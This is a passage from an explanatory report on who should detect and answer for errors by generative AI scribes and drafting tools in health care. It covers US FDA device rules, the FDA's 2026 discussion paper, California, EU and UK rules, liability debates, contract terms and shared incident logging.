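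If an alarm takes eight weeks at 10,000 notes a day, doctors will already have signed about 400,000 notes, far too many to reread. Staff can search for notes that fit the pattern they have found, such as telephone notes with an examination section, and correct those first. But if the hospital deletes transcripts after 30 days, it can no longer verify notes from the first few weeks. So it needs to keep the transcripts for its audit samples longer, and to stop routine deletion as soon as an alarm sounds.

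If the hospital has to switch the tool off, staff need another way to do the work. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that turning off even a faulty judge can be dangerous if that judge blocks unsafe outputs or sends urgent cases to a clinician. The hospital should therefore test the fallback before the tool goes live. For a scribe, the fallback is usually that doctors write their own notes. If the scribe saves two minutes per note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day will need another 40 minutes without it. A clinic that has filled that time with appointments will have to cancel some or accept rushed notes.

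Doctors who have used a scribe for years may also be slower without it, and new colleagues may never have worked without one. A clinic can check this by running one session a month without the scribe and timing the notes. It can then work out how many appointments to cancel if it has to switch the scribe off.

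## Who has to find the failure: hospital, supplier or regulator?

No single party has all the evidence needed to find a fault in a generative AI tool. The supplier knows which version wrote a draft, the hospital learns what happened to the patient afterwards, and the clinician knows what happened during the visit. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to do the monitoring. In the United States, many AI scribes and drafting tools fall outside medical device rules, so who monitors them depends mostly on contracts.

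### What each party can see

A fault that one doctor almost never encounters can occur often across a supplier's customers. Suppose an update makes an AI scribe confuse a new drug with an older one in one note out of 10,000. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would encounter the error about once every two working years. A hospital that produces 10,000 notes a day would have five such notes in a working week, and a supplier whose product writes a million notes a week would have 100.

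Suppose clinicians notice a third of these errors and report one in ten of those they notice. The hospital would receive one report about every six weeks and would probably treat it as an isolated error. If the hospitals passed their reports on, the supplier would receive about three a week and could match them to the date of its update, but it wouldn't know whether any patient had taken the wrong drug.

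| Party | What it knows or controls | What it can't easily see | Why it may leave monitoring to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Versions, instructions and use at many sites | What happened to patients | Its contract makes a clinician responsible for checking each draft |
| Hospital | Records, local settings and consequences | Unannounced changes and other hospitals' results | It paid for a product that should work |
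| Clinician | The patient and the visit | Other clinicians' drafts | She assumes that the hospital has tested the tool |

A fourth party is often involved, because many suppliers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about such models makes it hard to trace an error to its source. If the output contains a wrong dose, the supplier may not know whether the fault lies in its own instructions to the foundation model or in the model itself.

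The groups that represent these parties have mostly asked for someone else to be responsible for finding failures. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argued that vendors must be accountable for the continuing integrity of their products. It asked for standards that would set performance measures and thresholds for further evaluation, and require vendors to tell users how well a device is working. The association has fair reasons, since hospitals often can't see inside the systems and some rural hospitals don't have the staff to monitor them.

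But the same letter asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clarify that these standards would not apply to administrative tools or clinical decision support. If the FDA agreed, hospitals would have no such standards for many of the generative tools they use most. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

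Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive vendors should supply products that keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening". She said academic medical centres scrutinise their AI tools closely, which smaller hospitals can rarely do.

An older predictive tool, Epic's sepsis model, shows how a poor product can stay in use under this arrangement. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external validation study, according to a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Hospitals widely deployed the model as decision support without FDA clearance, so only they oversaw it.

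### Which tools are medical devices in the United States?

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of that definition, including software for administrative support. Decision-support software for health professionals is also outside it if it meets four conditions:

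1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers under that guidance whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it, and whether the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation. The guidance also describes products that may be devices but for which the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules. The Legal 500's *What Investors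 Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one new feature or marketing claim can change a product's status.

In the invented visit about dizziness, a scribe that only writes down what the doctor and patient said is probably not a device, because it is documenting the visit. If it also suggests that a blood-pressure tablet caused the dizziness, it is offering decision support, but it may still fall outside the definition of a device if the doctor can see the facts and the guideline behind the suggestion. If it interprets the patient's ECG, it fails the first condition.

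The fourth condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a tool's recommendations. It doesn't require evidence that they do, or that they catch errors when they do. A link to a guideline may help a product meet the condition even if hardly anyone opens it. The law therefore exempts these tools partly because of a check that may not work, since reviewers often miss errors.

Suppliers have good reason to keep their tools outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. A government spokesperson told the same outlet that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI.

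*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice, gives a different account. It says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product with a narrow LLM function that works under a clinician's supervision. It describes the product as talking with the patient but following a fixed protocol underneath. The two accounts may differ only on whether the product counts as a generative AI device. Either way, very few generative tools have been through FDA review.

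### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's page on the paper says it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. Most AI scribes could therefore remain outside any rules that follow.

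The paper grades risk by how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output and by how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. In the FDA's examples, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. MedTech Dive reports that software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by itself may carry a different risk from software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

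Some tools are hard to classify. A chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. A triage tool can do harm by sending too few or too many people to hospital. Patients may also be less able than clinicians to judge an answer, so the FDA asks whether tools for patients should rank higher.

On this grid, supervision by a clinician lowers a tool's risk. Lenz explains that more autonomous software gets less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm. But supervision lowers the risk only to the extent that the supervisor catches errors. If doctors catch a third of a tool's serious errors, supervision removes a third of the risk, and a manufacturer would have to measure the share of errors caught before claiming a larger reduction.

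Nobody can test every possible input, so before a device reaches the market, the FDA would assess it somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors. The first stage, benchmarking, tests the finished product on fixed tasks. Innolitics describes ten areas, including knowledge of current guidelines, dose calculations, consistency across repeated runs and performance with different accents. The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks how the device performs in conditions closer to real care. The options include old cases, silent mode (which the FDA calls "shadow deployment"), actors, clinicians' judgments and a prospective study.

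The paper covers testing methods in more detail than the standard a device must meet. Lenz objects that it doesn't explain how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device must do, although the pass marks depend on that specification.

For devices already in use, the paper describes three kinds of monitoring:

- The manufacturer periodically repeats the benchmarks and compares the results with the thresholds the device met before launch.
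- Independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer watches for drift in the device's performance.

These resemble the reference-set reruns and audits that a hospital can do itself, and have the same strengths and limits. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying an LLM that grades test results should meet the same standard of independence as a human expert.

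### Can monitoring make up for less testing?

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for stronger monitoring after launch. Innolitics supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of premarket studies can bankrupt companies before they sell anything. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the change, but its first argument is sound because a premarket study can't test an update that doesn't exist yet.

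The objection is that patients bear the risk while the monitoring gathers evidence. Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 cases before launch instead of 300 and finds no serious errors. The highest plausible rate of serious errors is then about 3% instead of 1%. At 10,000 outputs a day, that allows up to 200 more faulty outputs a day. If monitoring took eight five-day weeks to raise an alarm, there could be 8,000 more faulty outputs.

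The exchange is easier to defend when clinicians can reverse the errors and monitoring finds them within days. It also works only if someone can force a manufacturer to act on the results. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, while the proposals for testing before launch seem to fit existing procedures.

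Who would do the monitoring is also undecided. According to MedTech Dive, the paper makes manufacturers responsible but says clinicians, healthcare institutions and payers may have a role. The FDA asks how to divide the duties among them. It also asks how a manufacturer should detect updates to a foundation model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods.

The paper also suggests that a foundation-model developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the FDA for device makers to refer to in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the file could include commitments to give notice of updates. Innolitics also quotes the paper's caveat that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

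### What followed the paper

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 people and organisations responded and that their advice differed widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes as a way of thinking about risk but asked the FDA to limit the framework to tools that meet the legal definition of a device.

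Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington points out that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

Congress may act first on the boundary between the FDA and the government's health IT office. On 29 October Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, and invited comments until 1 December. It would specify which AI products belong to each agency and let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

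Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the draft bill includes a pilot programme to improve surveillance of devices in use, and a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of 2026, so the bill will need another sponsor. With a clearer boundary, suppliers would know which office to deal with, but that alone wouldn't oblige anyone to audit a scribe's notes.

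### California exempts messages that a clinician has read

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to tell them so and explain how to reach a human. The rule applies whether or not the AI tool is a medical device. It exempts administrative messages, such as appointment reminders, and messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

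The exemption has a sensible basis. A doctor who reads and sends a draft takes responsibility for what it says, and patients might soon ignore a label that appeared on every message. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft.

But the law sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read the message. In the messaging simulation described earlier, physicians looked at dangerous drafts and sent them unedited. In real care in California, patients would probably have received those messages without a label. Patients can therefore infer from a missing label, at most, that someone looked at the message.

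### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out duties for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which the Act calls deployers. According to Cognizant's summary, a hospital using such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor how the system works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the supplier and the authorities.

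Article 14 also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of. This comes closer to the problem than the American test because it covers how people behave as well as what they can see. But it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date covers uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage. The second covers AI in products with their own EU safety rules, which in the original Act include medical devices. A tool that only documents a visit may not count as high-risk, and its users would then have none of the duties in Article 26.

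Under the guidance on scribes that NHS England first published in April 2025, software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. US law draws the boundary differently, so the same scribe could be a medical device in England but not in the United States. Even if a scribe is a device, its notes may not have been independently tested, because manufacturers of the lowest class of device declare for themselves that their products comply.

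The guidance also calls for two safety assessments, one by the manufacturer and one by the organisation that uses the product. This is better than leaving both assessments to one of them, since neither can see all the risks.

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs AI Airlock, a programme in which suppliers and hospitals try out ways of regulating medical AI. One of its first projects was FAMOS, the radiology monitoring service described earlier. FAMOS compared two hospitals and showed that radiologists at one agreed with the AI more readily than those at the other. Neither hospital could have noticed this difference from its own figures.

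### Should the clinician who signs be liable?

One view is that the clinician should be responsible because she makes the decision. She knows the patient and can reject the draft. If she weren't responsible for what she signed, she would have less reason to read it carefully, and a patient would find it harder to identify who had made a mistake. Curtis, a panellist quoted in Medical Economics, said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do.

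At least one court has found a developer not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim reports that the case was a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The tool was not an LLM, but suppliers of AI scribes can write the same clause into their licences.

The opposing view is that this burdens the person least able to find a systematic fault. The American Medical Association (AMA) gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way of checking what the system read. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the developer or the buyer is often better able to reduce the risk.

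On 9 November 2026 the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that liability for a defective product should rest with its vendor, manufacturer or distributor. The policy also asks for protection for physicians who decline to use a tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim adds that AI companies should have to carry liability insurance and publish performance data, and that hospitals or insurers that require physicians to use a product should be held responsible for harmful errors that result.

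The AMA represents physicians, so its position is as predictable as the hospitals'. It wants to protect physicians who use a tool as intended, and in June it also adopted a policy that physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care. The two policies are compatible if the protection covers only faults that a careful reviewer couldn't have found, but not if it also covers a doctor who signs a scribe's notes without reading them. The intended use of a scribe includes checking its notes, so that doctor isn't using it as intended.

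A more useful principle comes from the AMA's October framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, says it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Three invented cases show how that might work:

- A scribe invents a heart examination and the doctor signs the note unread. She knew that she hadn't examined the heart and could have deleted the line, so much of the responsibility is hers.
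- An unannounced update halves some drug doses in many hospitals. The supplier controlled the change and could have tested it first.
- A hospital's audit finds wrong doses, but the hospital leaves the scribe running for a month. It knew about the danger and could have stopped it.

Real cases will often combine all three. The principle may also discourage parties from looking for risks, since knowing about a risk makes them more accountable. Courts or legislators would have to hold suppliers and hospitals accountable for risks that reasonable monitoring would have revealed. Otherwise, a party that audits its notes would be worse off than one that doesn't.

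The answer also matters to patients. The AMA is concerned that they may be unable to recover damages for harm from defective or badly implemented AI, Mintz reports. In the EU, according to Cognizant, the new Product Liability Directive makes companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps liable as manufacturers, so an injured patient there has a clearer party to claim against.

### What a hospital can ask for in a contract

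A hospital that buys a tool this year can't wait for the law, but it can negotiate some of the information it lacks.

| Contract term | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| Notice before a change to the model, its instructions or its document search | Rerun the reference set first |
| A version identifier on every draft | Compare error rates between versions |
| Access to logs and transcripts for an agreed period | Verify notes after an alarm |
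| A right to return to the previous version | Contain a harmful update |
| Prompt notice of serious faults at other sites | Look for the same fault locally |
| Liability that follows control | Avoid paying for faults that only the supplier could have found |

Recording the version identifier takes little effort and can save weeks of investigation. Suppose two versions of a scribe each wrote half the notes over some period, and auditors find 17 serious errors, 15 of them from the newer version. If both versions were equally prone to serious errors, the newer one would account for 15 or more of the 17 only about once in 850 times. Without the identifier, staff would have to guess when the version changed.

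A hospital that is notified of a change by its supplier still doesn't know whether the notes are worse. The supplier may also not know about a change to the foundation model its product uses. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch such changes. A hospital could ask its supplier to do the same and share the results, though the test would miss any fault that doesn't affect its cases.

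The foundation-model company may also withdraw a model, restrict its use in health care or cut off access. The Legal 500 advises investors to examine these risks. Any of them could force a hospital to change models at short notice, so the contract should specify how much warning the hospital gets, and the supplier should explain what it would use instead.

The liability terms deserve a lawyer's attention because some contracts include an indemnification clause, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Such a clause can make the hospital pay for a fault in the supplier's software. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework targets these clauses. A small clinic has little power to get one removed on its own, but clinics that buy together could ask for common terms.

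### Shared logs and incident reports

Even a good contract gives a hospital only its own data. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori et al., 2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for recording each use of a clinical AI model. Each entry has nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the target (such as the patient), the inputs, intermediate material, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. The format is based on the standard event logs that computer engineers use to trace faults across different machines.

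If hospitals used the same format, they could pool their records, and the supplier wouldn't have to be the only one able to compare sites. Hospitals could then find the drug-name error described at the start of this section within days. They could filter entries by model version, compare the drug in the transcript with the drug in the note, and see whether the mismatch began with an update.

The inputs and outputs contain private medical information, and storing them for millions of visits is expensive, so the proposal allows hospitals to log a sample chosen by risk. The outcome field will often stay empty, and an entry can't show how carefully a doctor read the draft. The proposed format's value will depend on whether suppliers build it into their products.

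Incident reporting already exists for medical devices in the United States, but the form suits hardware better than LLMs. The American Hospital Association notes that the form's categories are malfunction, injury and death, and that it doesn't cover risks specific to AI. The Association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. For a generative tool, it would be even more useful to record the version, the source, the draft and the final text. An investigator can learn little from "wrong dose in note" alone, but with the transcript, the draft and the version, they can see whether the scribe transcribed the dose incorrectly, the LLM changed it or the doctor mistyped it.

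Manufacturers have to report problems to the FDA only for medical devices, so a serious error by an AI scribe that isn't a device may never reach the agency. It may go into the hospital's own incident system, where staff could classify it as a documentation mistake and never record that AI was involved. A hospital can fix part of this by adding a box for AI to its incident form and sending those reports to the supplier. It could also share them with other hospitals that use the same product, since a supplier has little reason to publicise its product's faults.
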